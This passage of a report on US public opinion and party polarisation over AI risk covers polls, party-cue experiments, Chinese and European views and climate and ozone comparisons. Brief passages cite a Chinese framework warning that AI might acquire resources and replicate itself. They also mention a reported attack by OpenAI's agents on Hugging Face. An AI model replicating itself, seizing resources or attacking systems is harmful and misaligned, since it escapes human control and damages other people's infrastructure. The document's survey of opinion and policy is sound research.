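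The poll suggests that some Republicans doubt the danger, while others accept it but fear losing to China more. Safety advocates would need to persuade the first group with evidence about AI systems. A verifiable agreement with China would do more to win over the second group than another warning.

### Which party do voters trust?

Pollsters disagree about whether either party has an advantage on AI.

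The simplest reason the polls differ is that some let people reject both parties. Fox News polled 1,001 registered voters on 17–20 April 2026 and found 51% for the Democrats and 46% for the Republicans, so almost everyone chose a party. When ABC, the Post and Ipsos asked in October, 49% said they trusted neither party, 26% chose the Democrats and 19% the Republicans. AP-NORC also let people say they trusted both equally. Nearly two in ten did, about four in ten trusted neither, and the rest split between the parties. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* reports 23% for the Democrats, 25% for the Republicans and a majority for neither or don't know.

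Among respondents who chose a party, the Democratic share is 53% in the Fox poll, 58% in the ABC poll and 48% in Navigator's. Sampling error and timing could account for much of this modest spread. ABC found the parties roughly level in April, so the Democratic lead is recent. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* describes a "significant advantage" for the Democrats among 1,074 likely voters questioned on 16, 17 and 20 September, in the week of the "hoax" posts. Likely voters follow the news more than other adults, so they may also be quicker to associate an issue with a party.

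The size of the "neither" group matters more than the lead. Only about half of the Democrats and half of the Republicans in the AP-NORC poll thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI, and about three in ten in each party said neither was. If AI had been fully absorbed into party politics, most partisans would trust their own side almost automatically. Voters also distrusted both parties on AI in an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters from 27 February to 3 March, The Washington Times reported.

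Republicans are also divided over Trump's handling of AI. In the ABC poll, 80% of those who identified with the MAGA movement approved of it, but only 49% of other Republicans did. That 31-point difference is larger than the gap between the two parties on inequality. However, identifying with MAGA partly means liking Trump, which explains some of the difference.

### Changed minds or changed parties?

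Pew's series and Jones's daily survey are repeated cross-sections, in which a new sample answers the same question each round. They reliably show how the parties' totals have changed but not how any individual changed, because none of these surveys followed the same people from year to year.

In a group of 100 Republicans and 100 Democrats who matched Pew's 2023 survey, 59 Republicans and 46 Democrats would be more concerned than excited about AI, or 105 people in all. In a group that matched the 2026 survey, the figures would be 49 and 56, which also add up to 105. The total is the same even though concern fell among Republicans and rose among Democrats.

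Either of two changes could have produced the 49 and 56. Ten Republicans could have stopped being more concerned than excited while ten Democrats started, with nobody changing party. Or ten worried Republicans could have become Democrats while ten unworried Democrats became Republicans, with nobody changing their mind about AI. A pollster with a fresh sample each year couldn't distinguish between these changes or any mixture of them.

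The second history is much less likely. It would require one person in ten to have changed party within three years, all in the direction that matched their view of AI. People who left a party over inflation or immigration would hold a mix of views about AI, so their moves would mostly cancel out. Houston's finding that people usually changed their opinions on education to fit their party is also evidence against it. But some people did switch parties between 2023 and 2026, and the 2024 election gave them plenty of reasons to.

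People can also change their ideological labels. A Democrat who has always disliked AI might have called herself moderate in 2023 and liberal in 2026 for reasons unrelated to technology. She would then add to the rise in concern among liberal Democrats without having changed her mind about AI.

A third possibility is that something other than party, such as age, drives the change. Younger voters lean Democratic, and younger adults were the most pessimistic about AI in the ABC poll: 65% of those under 30 called it bad for society, compared with 53% of people aged 40 and over. Jones found that support for AI also fell faster among younger people, by an extra 0.092 points per year for each decade younger they were. That difference is too small to matter much here. If Republicans are on average five years older than Democrats, it would create a gap between the parties of about 0.09 points after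 two years, on a scale from −3 to +3.

Researchers can avoid part of the problem by recording a person's party before asking about AI. Annenberg takes party from an earlier survey, so a question about data centres can't change which party people report. A long-running panel would do more, because it could also show movement that the totals hide. A ten-point net rise in concern among Democrats might mean that ten in every hundred became worried, or that thirty did while twenty stopped worrying. The second would suggest that a campaign could still shift opinions in either direction. In *Mapping the Mindsets*, Magistro (2026) announced a two-year project with Borwein and the political scientist Michael Alvarez to track how Americans' beliefs about AI at work change.

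## Experiments and before-and-after comparisons: do party cues change views of AI risk?

Republicans and Democrats have swapped positions on AI since 2021, and each party's supporters now lean the way its leaders do. Supporters may have followed their leaders or reacted on their own to the same events. Surveys can't easily separate these explanations because researchers don't control what respondents have heard, as they do in an experiment.

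### How a party-cue experiment works

Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 Republicans whether the government should test advanced AI systems before companies release them. A computer randomly gives each person one of two versions of the question. One describes only the policy, and the other adds that President Trump opposes it. Random assignment makes the two groups roughly similar in age, income and earlier opinions. If 60% of the people who see the plain version support testing and 50% of the others do, Trump's name probably explains the difference, because chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than six points between groups of 500.

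Barber and Pope (2023), in *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*, ran a party-cue experiment around the 2018 midterm elections. Before the vote, 978 people said how much they cared about each of 20 issues. After it, they said whether they supported or opposed a policy on each issue. Some questions gave only the policy, some added that Trump held the liberal position, and others added that he held the conservative one. Trump had contradicted himself enough that the researchers could attribute either position to him.

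Answers counted as 1 for the liberal side, −1 for the conservative side and 0 for "don't know". When the question put Trump on the liberal side, Republicans who didn't care about the issue at all moved 0.32 points to the left on average, and those who cared very much moved 0.22. A shift of 0.22 is what you would see if 11 in every 100 of these Republicans switched from the conservative side to the liberal side. When the question put Trump on the conservative side, Republicans who cared very much moved 0.18 points to the right. Those who didn't care at all moved only 0.06, too little to distinguish from chance.

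Many Republicans followed Trump even when he went against their party's usual line, but strong feelings about an issue kept some from doing so. Barber and Pope acknowledge that they can't tell whether people were following the party or Trump himself.

It is hard to say what this predicts for AI. The "hoax" posts fit the usual Republican dislike of regulation but contradicted what many Republicans believed about the danger. Few voters rank AI among their top issues, which makes them easier to move in an unfamiliar direction but perhaps harder to move in a familiar one.

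Other research suggests that party cues about AI should be weaker than most. In two large experiments, Tappin and Mckay (2026, *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*) found that cues have less influence on people who have information about the policy, though thinking harder doesn't reduce that influence by itself. In three experiments by Robison (*Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times*), cues had less influence when people also learned that the party had taken its position because of lobbyists and donors. Barber and Pope cite earlier work in which conflicting signals from within a party had a similar effect. In 2026, Steve Bannon contradicted the president and AI investors spent heavily on the midterms, but Republicans who hadn't followed this would have had only the president's word to go on.

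Researchers have rarely gone back to check whether a cue's effect lasted. Most results describe people's opinions minutes after they read the name.

### The experiments closest to AI risk

No published experiment seems to have attached a party's or leader's name to a claim that AI could escape human control or kill everyone. The nearest test of a leader's name is a Politico poll of more than 2,000 people, in which views of data centres "swing noticeably" when the question links them with Trump, according to E&E News' *What do people know about data centers?* The swing could come from Republicans becoming more favourable, Democrats becoming less favourable, or both.

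Two polls about testing AI systems allow a rough comparison. In May 2026, ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) told 750 Republican voters that Trump was considering a plan to let the government test advanced systems for national security risks before their release. About 76% supported it. ARI, or Americans for Responsible Innovation, is an advocacy group that favours AI rules. Some weeks later, the AI Policy Institute asked about a "formal review process" before the release of the most advanced models, and 64% of Republicans were in favour, according to Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*

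Trump's name may account for some of the 12 points, but so may the mention of national security, the different samples or the executive order on AI that he signed between the two polls. If his name did have an effect, it raised support for a safety measure. A party cue can raise or lower support for AI safety, depending on what the leader says.

The largest experiment on political messages about AI leaves out parties. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Some read nothing. The others read a statement in which an invented politician said AI and automation would be good for the economy, bad for it, or a mixture of the two. They had to answer questions about the statement correctly before continuing. Among those who read nothing, 64% wanted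 politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition on the subject. The table shows how much each of the other groups differed from them, in percentage points.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |

The statements mostly influenced people who started with a different view, so opinions moved closer together. Political ideology made no significant difference. When 2,991 of the respondents answered again about two months later, the effects on their policy preferences had disappeared.

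Battiston and colleagues describe this as "politicizing" AI, and conclude that politicians have little to gain from doing so. But their politician belonged to no party, so the experiment shows how people respond to an argument about AI and jobs when they can't tell which side it comes from. If the same words had carried a party label, opinions might have split along party lines.

A smaller experiment may be more relevant to the culture war. In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, Wang (2026) registered a plan to ask some people to reflect on their economic identity, others on their cultural identity and others on neither. All would then answer questions about AI policy and divide $100 among four organisations. If thinking about cultural identity changed the answers, that would suggest people can come to see AI as a cultural question. However, with 600 to 800 participants,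 Wang could reliably detect a difference between identity groups only if it was at least about half a standard deviation. The 6.7-point effect in the table is about a seventh of a standard deviation, so even if Wang finds no difference, there could still be an effect of ordinary size.

### Five statements without their speakers

In January 2026 the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, published *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone 2026), which looks at first like a test of party cues. Toscano and Stone surveyed almost 6,200 people, many of them in five Republican states and Michigan, and asked for their reactions to quotations from five prominent people.

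| Speaker | Gist of the statement | Voters who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | AI's builders must cultivate moral discernment | 60% |
| Senator Josh Hawley | AI works against the working man and for a rich elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman | AI will speed up science and greatly improve life | 38% |
| David Sacks | America must cut red tape so that its AI companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

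Toscano and Stone hid the speakers' names to avoid biasing the answers, so respondents were judging the words. The ranking therefore doesn't show that Americans trust the pope more than Altman on AI. It partly reflects how easy each statement is to accept. Few people oppose justice and reverence for life, while Andreessen's statement makes a far bolder claim, and 31% disagreed with it. To measure the effect of cues, the researchers would have had to show a random half of the sample the same words with the names attached. They could then have tested, for example, whether Democrats liked Hawley's attack on a rich elite less when they knew a Republican had written it.

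The same survey did include an experiment with party labels. Respondents said whether they would be more or less likely to vote for a Democratic or Republican candidate, chosen at random, who took one of three positions: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state regulation of AI, or speeding up permits for power plants that serve data centres. Liability was popular with both Trump and Harris voters. Republican voters in the most Republican states were less likely to vote for Republican candidates who supported limiting state regulation, although Trump had recently signed an order pushing for a light national framework. In Democratic states, Republican voters were more likely to vote for such candidates.

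That last result contradicts the report's conclusion that no pro-AI position wins votes. (The institute had campaigned against pre-emption.) The experiment also measured how a candidate's position on AI affects support for the candidate, whereas a party-cue experiment would measure how the candidate's party affects support for the position. Still, it is evidence that some Republican voters don't automatically accept what their side proposes on AI.

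### When a party uses AI to deceive

Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, used party labels differently, to assign blame. They ran two experiments in June 2024 with Americans from the online panel Prolific. In one, 1,985 people either read about one way campaigns use AI (to deceive voters, run their own operations or reach voters) or read nothing. Deception included fake videos and messages from invented supporters. Everyone then said whether they would support an immediate ban, at least for now, on building and using powerful AI systems.

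This ban was supported by 38% of people who had read about deception and 29% of those who had read nothing. With 497 people in each group, the true difference could be from about 3 to 15 points. Reading a few paragraphs about election deception made people more willing to halt a whole technology, most of which has nothing to do with elections.

The other experiment involved 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents. Some read that Democratic candidates had used AI deceptively, some read that Republican candidates had, and some read nothing. Democrats' support for a ban rose significantly whichever party they read about, so their concern about AI deception was not limited to Republicans' use of it. Among people who read nothing, 39% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats favoured a ban, a gap in the same direction as the one in Pew's survey that year.

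Both Democrats and Republicans saw their own party's deception as a violation of norms, but they didn't rate the party any lower for it. So a party could use AI to deceive voters without hurting its own standing, while making the public more supportive of strict AI rules. However, the experiment was run before the parties switched places, and a Democrat reading about Republican deepfakes in 2026 might react differently. The texts were also short, and Jungherr and colleagues did not try to recruit a representative sample for the experiment on blame.

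### Who gives the warning

Party cues can also come from the person or product delivering a message. According to the asteroid essay, an expert with visible party politics loses credibility, and an experiment on chatbots supports a version of this. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about economic policy. It was 28% less persuasive to people who had first read that it was biased against their party. People may discount a human expert in the same way, but the experiment didn't test that.

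*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, is the only one of these studies to deal with catastrophic AI risk directly. Engagious held focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in July and August 2026. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how much they like what they are hearing. The July script argued that catastrophic risks deserved concern because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned about them. Liberals found this argument fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

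In August, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face, which most participants hadn't heard of. Many were horrified, and risks that people had dismissed in July now seemed plausible. The contrast suggests that conservatives distrusted the messengers more than the message. But the script also changed in other ways. For example, it now acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it called AI "dehumanizing" instead of saying that it made people dumber. The groups were small and Engagious didn't assign people at random, so the result is weak evidence by itself, but it would be worth testing in an experiment.

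The policies lost little support even though the first script failed. Participants backed measures such as government testing and an emergency "kill switch" whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This fits the Maryland surveys, in which most Republicans supported a federal AI agency.

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,142 Americans in which it made little difference whether a message about AI and the environment came from a scientist or a journalist. However, scientists and journalists are less clearly tied to a party than a president is.

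### September 2026 as a natural test

Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos asked Americans in August 2025 whether they worried about AI getting out of control, and asked again in October 2026, the month after Trump's "hoax" posts. About 62% were worried both times. The posts may have had no effect, but several other explanations also fit these results.

The earlier poll took place 13 months before the posts. Worry could have risen for a year, especially after the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, and then fallen back in September. The national total could also hide opposite shifts in the two parties, as Pew's did between 2023 and 2026.

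Other events also happened in the same weeks. Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slowdown came just before the posts, and the midterm campaign was under way throughout. By 9 September, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described how people outside the labs heard such warnings as a safety alarm. Other AI scientists quit over similar concerns, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Will be bigger than internet’*. On the day of the posts, Microsoft published a code of conduct saying that AI must stay under human control, according to Outlook India's *'Russia, Russia, Russia' Hoax*.

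The warnings probably increased worry, and the hoax posts may have reduced it, at least among Republicans. No change in worry could therefore mean that two large effects cancelled out or that there was no effect. Trump's message also changed on 29 September, when he signed an accord on outside checks of AI systems. People surveyed in October answered after both the hoax posts and the accord, and conflicting signals tend to weaken a cue.

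### What Republicans said straight after the posts

*Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters, ran closest to the event, on 15 and 16 September, a day or two after the posts. The published results don't name the pollster, so readers can't check its record or sponsor.

Asked what they prioritised most in AI, 73% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats chose safety over innovation. Without an earlier poll that used the same question, nobody can tell whether the Republican figure had fallen, but the posts clearly hadn't persuaded most Republicans to stop caring about AI safety. "Safety" is a broad word, though, and someone worried about children using chatbots could choose it while agreeing with Trump about extinction.

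Answers to the poll's other questions suggest that the cue may have had little effect because many Republicans hadn't noticed it or had misunderstood it. While 77% of Republicans approved of Trump's performance as president, only 40% approved of his handling of AI, and 42% weren't sure. Another question found that 28% of Republicans thought Trump himself put safety first, and 30% didn't know. Ipsos' *Where Republicans and Democrats stand on AI data centers* also found that at least half of each party's supporters were unsure which party's approach to AI they preferred.

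### Data centres, where the same questions recur

Pollsters have repeated questions about data centres more often than questions about AI risk. The Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* (2026) reports that, in Public First polls, opposition to a nearby data centre rose between January and July 2026 from 26% to 33% among Trump voters and from 33% to 53% among Harris voters. The gap between the two groups nearly tripled, from 7 to 20 points, before the "hoax" posts. Harris voters may have been reacting partly to Trump's support for the industry, but Trump voters also became more opposed despite it.

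Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* also compares answers to the same question. Opposition among all adults rose from 49% in the spring to 61% in the summer, and majorities of both parties were opposed. Over the same months, views of AI in general and demand for regulation didn't change. Data centre polls are therefore a poor substitute for polls on AI risk, because opinion on data centres can shift quickly while opinion on AI risk doesn't change.

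Before-and-after comparisons also need the same question each time. In the week after the posts, a poll put Republican opposition to data centres at 47%, according to *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails* (Stan, 2026). That looks like a seven-point fall after the president spoke when compared with Annenberg's 54% in the summer, but a 14-point rise when compared with Public First's 33% of Trump voters in July. The wording and samples differ, so neither comparison is sound.

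### How far the results agree

The experiments and the polls are both consistent with leaders' statements widening the gap between the parties without changing the national average. Endorsements mostly had that effect in the education experiments that Houston and his co-authors analysed. National worry about AI stayed flat while Pew's figures for the two parties diverged. But no AI experiment or poll has isolated the effect of a party leader's statement on views of catastrophic risk, so the two kinds of evidence agree only loosely.

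The results on how readily Republicans follow Trump conflict less than they seem to. Barber and Pope found that Republicans moved towards him on a wide range of issues, whereas most Republicans still put AI safety first after he had called AI risk a hoax. But Barber and Pope compared people who saw the cue with people who didn't, and nobody knows how many Republicans would have chosen safety if Trump had posted nothing. Barber and Pope's respondents also read his position in the question itself, while in September people had to come across it in the news, among many other voices.

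Battiston and colleagues found that the effect of a single statement disappeared within about two months, but the partisan trend in the surveys has lasted since 2024. If cues are causing the trend, they probably work through leaders and commentators repeating the same message for months, which none of these experiments tested.

A direct test would be easy to design. Researchers could tell a random half of Republicans and a random half of Democrats that Trump has called the idea of human extinction from AI a hoax, then ask everyone how likely such an extinction is. In the October ABC poll, 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 19%, the researchers would need about 1,050 Republicans in each group. They would also have to question them again months later to see whether the effect lasted. Jones's daily survey of support for AI development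 should also have data from before and after the posts, but its sample is too small to detect anything but a large change.

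## Comparisons with other countries and with earlier disputes

Americans made up most of the samples in the party-cue experiments, and the voters who swapped positions on AI between 2021 and 2026 were all Americans. The claim that AI safety is entering a "Western" culture war also implies that similar camps are forming in countries with other parties and leaders, which surveys abroad can test. The history of two environmental disputes helps in judging whether the American split is likely to grow.

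### Left and right in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each person made nine choices between pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. The survey randomly varied three features of each proposal: whether the rules aimed at people's safety or at innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote them, and whether they applied nationally or internationally. As in a party-cue experiment, random assignment means that if people pick safety proposals more often, the aim must be the reason.

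People chose the safety proposals about 56% of the time against 44%, a 12-point difference. Their preferences for governments over firms and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large.

Before collecting any data, Lundgren and Tallberg predicted that left-leaning people would be more supportive of rules written by governments. The difference was modest, and ideology was also a weak predictor of who would choose safety over innovation. People's expectations of AI predicted this choice much better. Those who thought AI was risky, unpredictable or likely to harm them chose safety more often.

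This is evidence against a worldwide split between left and right, but weaker evidence than it seems. The survey measured ideology with three economic questions, on income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities. A voter who wants generous pensions and opposes abortion would count as left-wing, although the culture war in Hunter's sense concerns her view of abortion, which none of the three questions covered.

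The ideology result also combines all seven countries, which could hide opposite patterns. Borwein and colleagues found in 2023 that people who expected AI to hurt workers leaned towards Trump in the United States and towards a left-wing party in Canada. Pooling two countries like that can make ideology seem irrelevant even though it matters in both. The seven-country survey was also done in 2025, when the American parties were briefly level in their concern about AI.

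At the end of 2025, the preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and weaker still in India and China. There was little sign that the Western publics in the sample were quarrelling over safety.

A politician looking for a division to exploit might do better with class. Lundgren and Tallberg compared people with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job to people with none of these. The first group's preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker. Lundgren and Tallberg hadn't planned this comparison in advance, so the result needs replicating, but it fits Bannon's story of executives against the people better than a story of left against right.

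### Germany and Italy beside the United States

In the 2024 experiment by Battiston and colleagues, an invented politician's statements about AI and jobs had similar effects in Germany, Italy and the United States, and on people on the left and the right. The researchers also found that parties in Europe and America said little about AI in their platforms or on social media. Most voters in late 2024 therefore had no party line on AI to follow, so we wouldn't expect them to have split by party.

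They didn't know much about the subject either. Only 24% of the people who had read no statement knew that language models work by prediction. Two thirds expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. But people were starting to look for guidance. In the follow-up survey, a quarter said they had looked up a political leader's position on AI or automation.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, found a left-right pattern in both the United States and Germany. In March 2024 they asked 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans to rate, from 1 to 7, how important four goals were when choosing an AI service.

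| Goal | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and reliable answers | 6.02 | 5.14 |
| Preventing illegal, dangerous or harmful content | 5.65 | 5.29 |
| Reducing bias between groups | 5.54 | 4.75 |
| Promoting positive values and an ideal picture of society | 4.55 | 4.43 |

In both countries, people on the left cared more than people on the right about the first three goals. Supporters of the Democrats and of the German Greens rated all four more highly than other people did. On reducing bias, party made a bigger difference in Germany than in the United States, so a partisan division over the values in AI systems isn't peculiar to America. (The comparison is uneven, since 47% of the American sample leaned Democratic and only 15% of the German sample leaned Green.)

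The study used "safety" to mean blocking harmful content, which is very different from preventing a loss of control over AI. It therefore adds to the evidence from researchers and state legislatures that bias is the issue connecting AI to older political disputes.

Trust in AI regulators also divides partly along political lines. For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI. According to a summary by IT-Online, a South African news site, people on the ideological right were more likely to trust the United States, as were Europeans who supported right-wing populist parties. Those Europeans were also less likely than others to trust the European Union. Trump's presidency may explain much of this, since Pew ran the survey in the spring of 2025. If it does, Europeans' views of AI rules could depend partly on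 American elections, and the American dispute could spread through parties that admire or detest Trump.

None of these surveys asked about humans losing control of AI, and all of them predate the "hoax" posts. They show a German version of the argument over bias and a European version of the argument over whom to trust, but they don't show any European party's supporters dividing over catastrophic risk.

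### How Chinese officials and scientists discuss loss of control

China has one ruling party and no contested national elections, so it shows how a government talks about AI risk when no opposition can take the other side. Its officials have discussed the risk more and more openly since early 2025.

In February 2025, China's new national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as threats to monitor and prevent, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025). That September, the standards committee TC260 and the national computer emergency centre published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. They wrote that future AI might "autonomously acquire external resources, replicate itself, and develop self-awareness", and might then compete with humanity for control. The passage,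 reprinted in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), resembles what a safety researcher in California might write.

In February 2026 a think tank under China's industry ministry added deception, self-awareness and loss of control to its benchmark for AI models, according to *AI Safety in China #26* by Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety in China. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, a speech to a conference in Shanghai in July, Xi (2026) said that AI must always remain under human control and that governments should keep refining measures to "forestall loss of control". By September the committee had published a third version of its framework and China's AI regulator had flagged loss-of-control risks, according to the headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

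Chinese scientists take part in the same discussions of AI safety as Western ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) had Chinese and Western scientists on its steering committee, and it has a section on assessing the risk of losing control of AI. In 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI proposed limits for several dangers, including loss of control. At "yellow lines" a developer should add safeguards, and at "red lines" it may have to stop development or release.

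It is harder to tell what officials mean by the phrase. Li Qiang, the legal scholar who wrote the Tsinghua glossary, found no established Chinese definition of it for AI. He proposed that it means either that a system fails to pursue the goals people intended or that people can't effectively supervise it and intervene. That covers everything from a faulty delivery robot to a machine takeover. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies called the speech Xi's first known mention of losing control of AI in particular, but doubted that he meant the danger that worries Western safety researchers. An essay in the party's main theory journal a day earlier suggested a wider idea, that people must keep their own judgement and power in an age of AI.

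It is also unclear how much weight China gives the danger. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, note that Framework 2.0 is not binding, and that control of politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules. They still think the framework is more than a diplomatic gesture, partly because officials released it at a domestic cybersecurity event instead of at the United Nations the following week.

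AI safety can't become party-coded in China as it can in the United States, because China has no opposition party. The nearest equivalent is a shift in government policy over time. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes policy moving back and forth between control and growth, depending on how strong China's leaders think its economy and technology are. Chinese officials may also disagree more than they can say in public, so the lack of open dispute is weak evidence that they agree.

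People in China also argue over the values in AI systems, but the state settles the arguments. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and Xi said in Shanghai that AI should not erode the uniqueness of national cultures. American supporters and opponents of the order against "woke AI" would probably both object to China's approach.

Officials in communist China describe much the same danger as Hinton and Amodei do, so the fear can't simply be a product of American party politics. This supports part of the claim that the culture war is irrelevant to AI risk. It also weakens Trump's charge that only China gains from the alarm, although Xi has not offered to slow Chinese development unilaterally.

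China also offers a rough test of how much party conflict matters. If it were the main obstacle to strong rules on catastrophic risk, a country without it should be well ahead. China does make companies register public chatbots and pass a security assessment before release, which is more than American federal law requires. But Zhang and colleagues say these measures mainly target content and security harms, and they were still recommending that regulators require tests for catastrophic risks. Meanwhile, California, New York and Illinois had passed binding laws on catastrophic risk despite party conflict. Something else must be holding Beijing back. One possible explanation is that China weighs development more heavily than risk, as Sheehan and Singer say, and the same motive operates in Washington.

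American politics still matters, because most of the leading companies are American. Each government's caution also depends on what it expects from the other, so an American president who treats safety as a partisan trick may make Beijing less willing to restrain its own firms.

### Climate change: twenty years from agreement to division

Climate change is the comparison Trump himself chose and the one AI safety advocates most fear. Gallup has polled Americans since 1997 on whether the effects of global warming have already begun. The figures below are rounded.

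| Year | Republicans who said yes | Democrats who said yes | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | about 50% | about 50% | near 0 |
| 2008 | about 40% | about 75% | about −35 |
| 2021 | about 30% | about 80% | about −50 |

The Republican and Democratic parties started with similar positions on climate change. George H. W. Bush, a Republican, promised in his 1988 campaign to fight the greenhouse effect, and in 1992 he signed the United Nations climate convention. In 2008 both presidential candidates, John McCain and Barack Obama, proposed a cap on carbon emissions, though the two parties' voters were already about 35 points apart on climate change. A year later, only eight House Republicans voted for a bill containing such a cap.

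In July 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 against joining any climate treaty that spared developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. Some of those senators doubted that climate change was a problem, while others wanted a better treaty. Motives were just as mixed in the 99–1 vote in 2025 against a ban on state AI laws, and that vote is an equally poor guide to where the parties will be in ten years.

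A partisan gap can widen while one party hardly moves. In Pew's surveys, the share of Democrats who called climate change a major threat to the country rose by about 20 points in the decade to 2022, while the Republican share stayed at around a quarter. On AI, voters in both parties have moved, in opposite directions.

The partisan gap on AI is still much smaller than the one on climate. It is 7 points on general concern and 16 on extinction, roughly between the climate gaps of 1997 and 2008, though the questions differ. But political leaders moved faster on AI. On climate, Republicans took about two decades to go from a president's promise to near-unanimous opposition in the House, while the "hoax" posts about AI came only three years after the joint Senate plan.

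### Ozone: a dispute that mostly stayed out of party politics

In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed the warning. In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later, governments agreed in Montreal to cut production of the gases. President Ronald Reagan, who generally opposed regulation, backed the treaty, and the Senate approved it 83–0.

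Negotiators agreed to cut CFCs under the Montreal Protocol before researchers had established that the chemicals were causing the Antarctic ozone hole. AI safety advocates can take some comfort from that, since they too are asking for rules before anyone can prove how likely the worst outcome is. But scientists could measure the ozone hole every spring, and there is no comparable way to measure how close we are to losing control of AI. The nearest equivalent so far is an incident such as the attack on Hugging Face.

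Ozone protection also met some partisan opposition. In 1995, after Republicans had won Congress, Tom DeLay, one of their leaders in the House, proposed repealing the ban on CFCs, and Arizona passed a law that purported to let people make them there. Neither had any practical effect, because by then the treaty was in force, companies had invested in substitutes, and few people had any reason to want CFCs back.

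### Why one dispute became partisan and the other didn't

**Threatened industries.** Coal, oil and gas producers spent decades opposing cuts in carbon emissions, which meant lower sales, and gave mostly to Republicans. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, supported limits on them from 1986 and then sold the replacements. CFCs were a small part of its business. AI falls between these cases. Investors such as Andreessen and Horowitz gave mainly to Republicans, as oil companies did, and AI construction matters far more to the economy than refrigerants did. But Anthropic helps to fund a campaign for binding rules, and AI companies supported the Illinois law. Some AI companies have also said that their main product might kill everyone, which no oil company did.

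DuPont could give up CFCs and stay in business because refrigerators work with other gases. An AI company can likewise sell a more carefully tested model in place of a less tested one, which is why audits and safety reports are relatively easy for it to accept. But the comparison fails for a pause, because the company has nothing to sell in place of a model that the law forbids it to build. The politics of testing may therefore come to resemble that of ozone, while the politics of a pause may come to resemble that of coal.

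The standard remedies for climate change were taxes, regulation and treaties, which conservatives already disliked. In 2014 the psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay tested whether dislike of a remedy makes people doubt the problem. They gave people the same scientific forecast of warming, paired with different solutions. Among Republicans, 22% accepted the forecast when the solution was government regulation, compared with 55% when it relied on the free market. Democrats' answers hardly changed.

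AI safety advocates also ask for agencies and treaties, so the same thing could happen. It hasn't yet shown up strongly in surveys, and most Republicans in the Maryland poll supported both. The available remedies are also more varied, and several appeal to conservatives, including liability for harm to children, limits on selling chips to China and national security tests of new models. Campbell and Kay's result suggests that the choice of remedy may affect belief in the danger as well as support for the bill. A Republican who first hears of AI risk as the reason for a national security test could take it more seriously than one who first hears of it as the reason for Sanders's ban.

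The costs are also different. Carbon taxes raise everybody's fuel bills, whereas a slowdown in AI would hit investors first, and many voters would welcome fewer data centres. Both disputes have raised worries about competition with China, among senators in 1997 and Trump voters in 2026.

Al Gore, a former Democratic vice president, became the public face of climate change, and his 2006 film about it came out as the partisan gap was widening. Most of the division already existed by 2012, when Trump wrote that the Chinese had created the concept of global warming to harm American manufacturing. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula, political scientists who studied decades of news coverage, found that Democratic politicians' statements on climate were prominent early and that Republican scepticism grew in response. On this account, Republican voters formed their views partly by seeing which position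 Democrats took.

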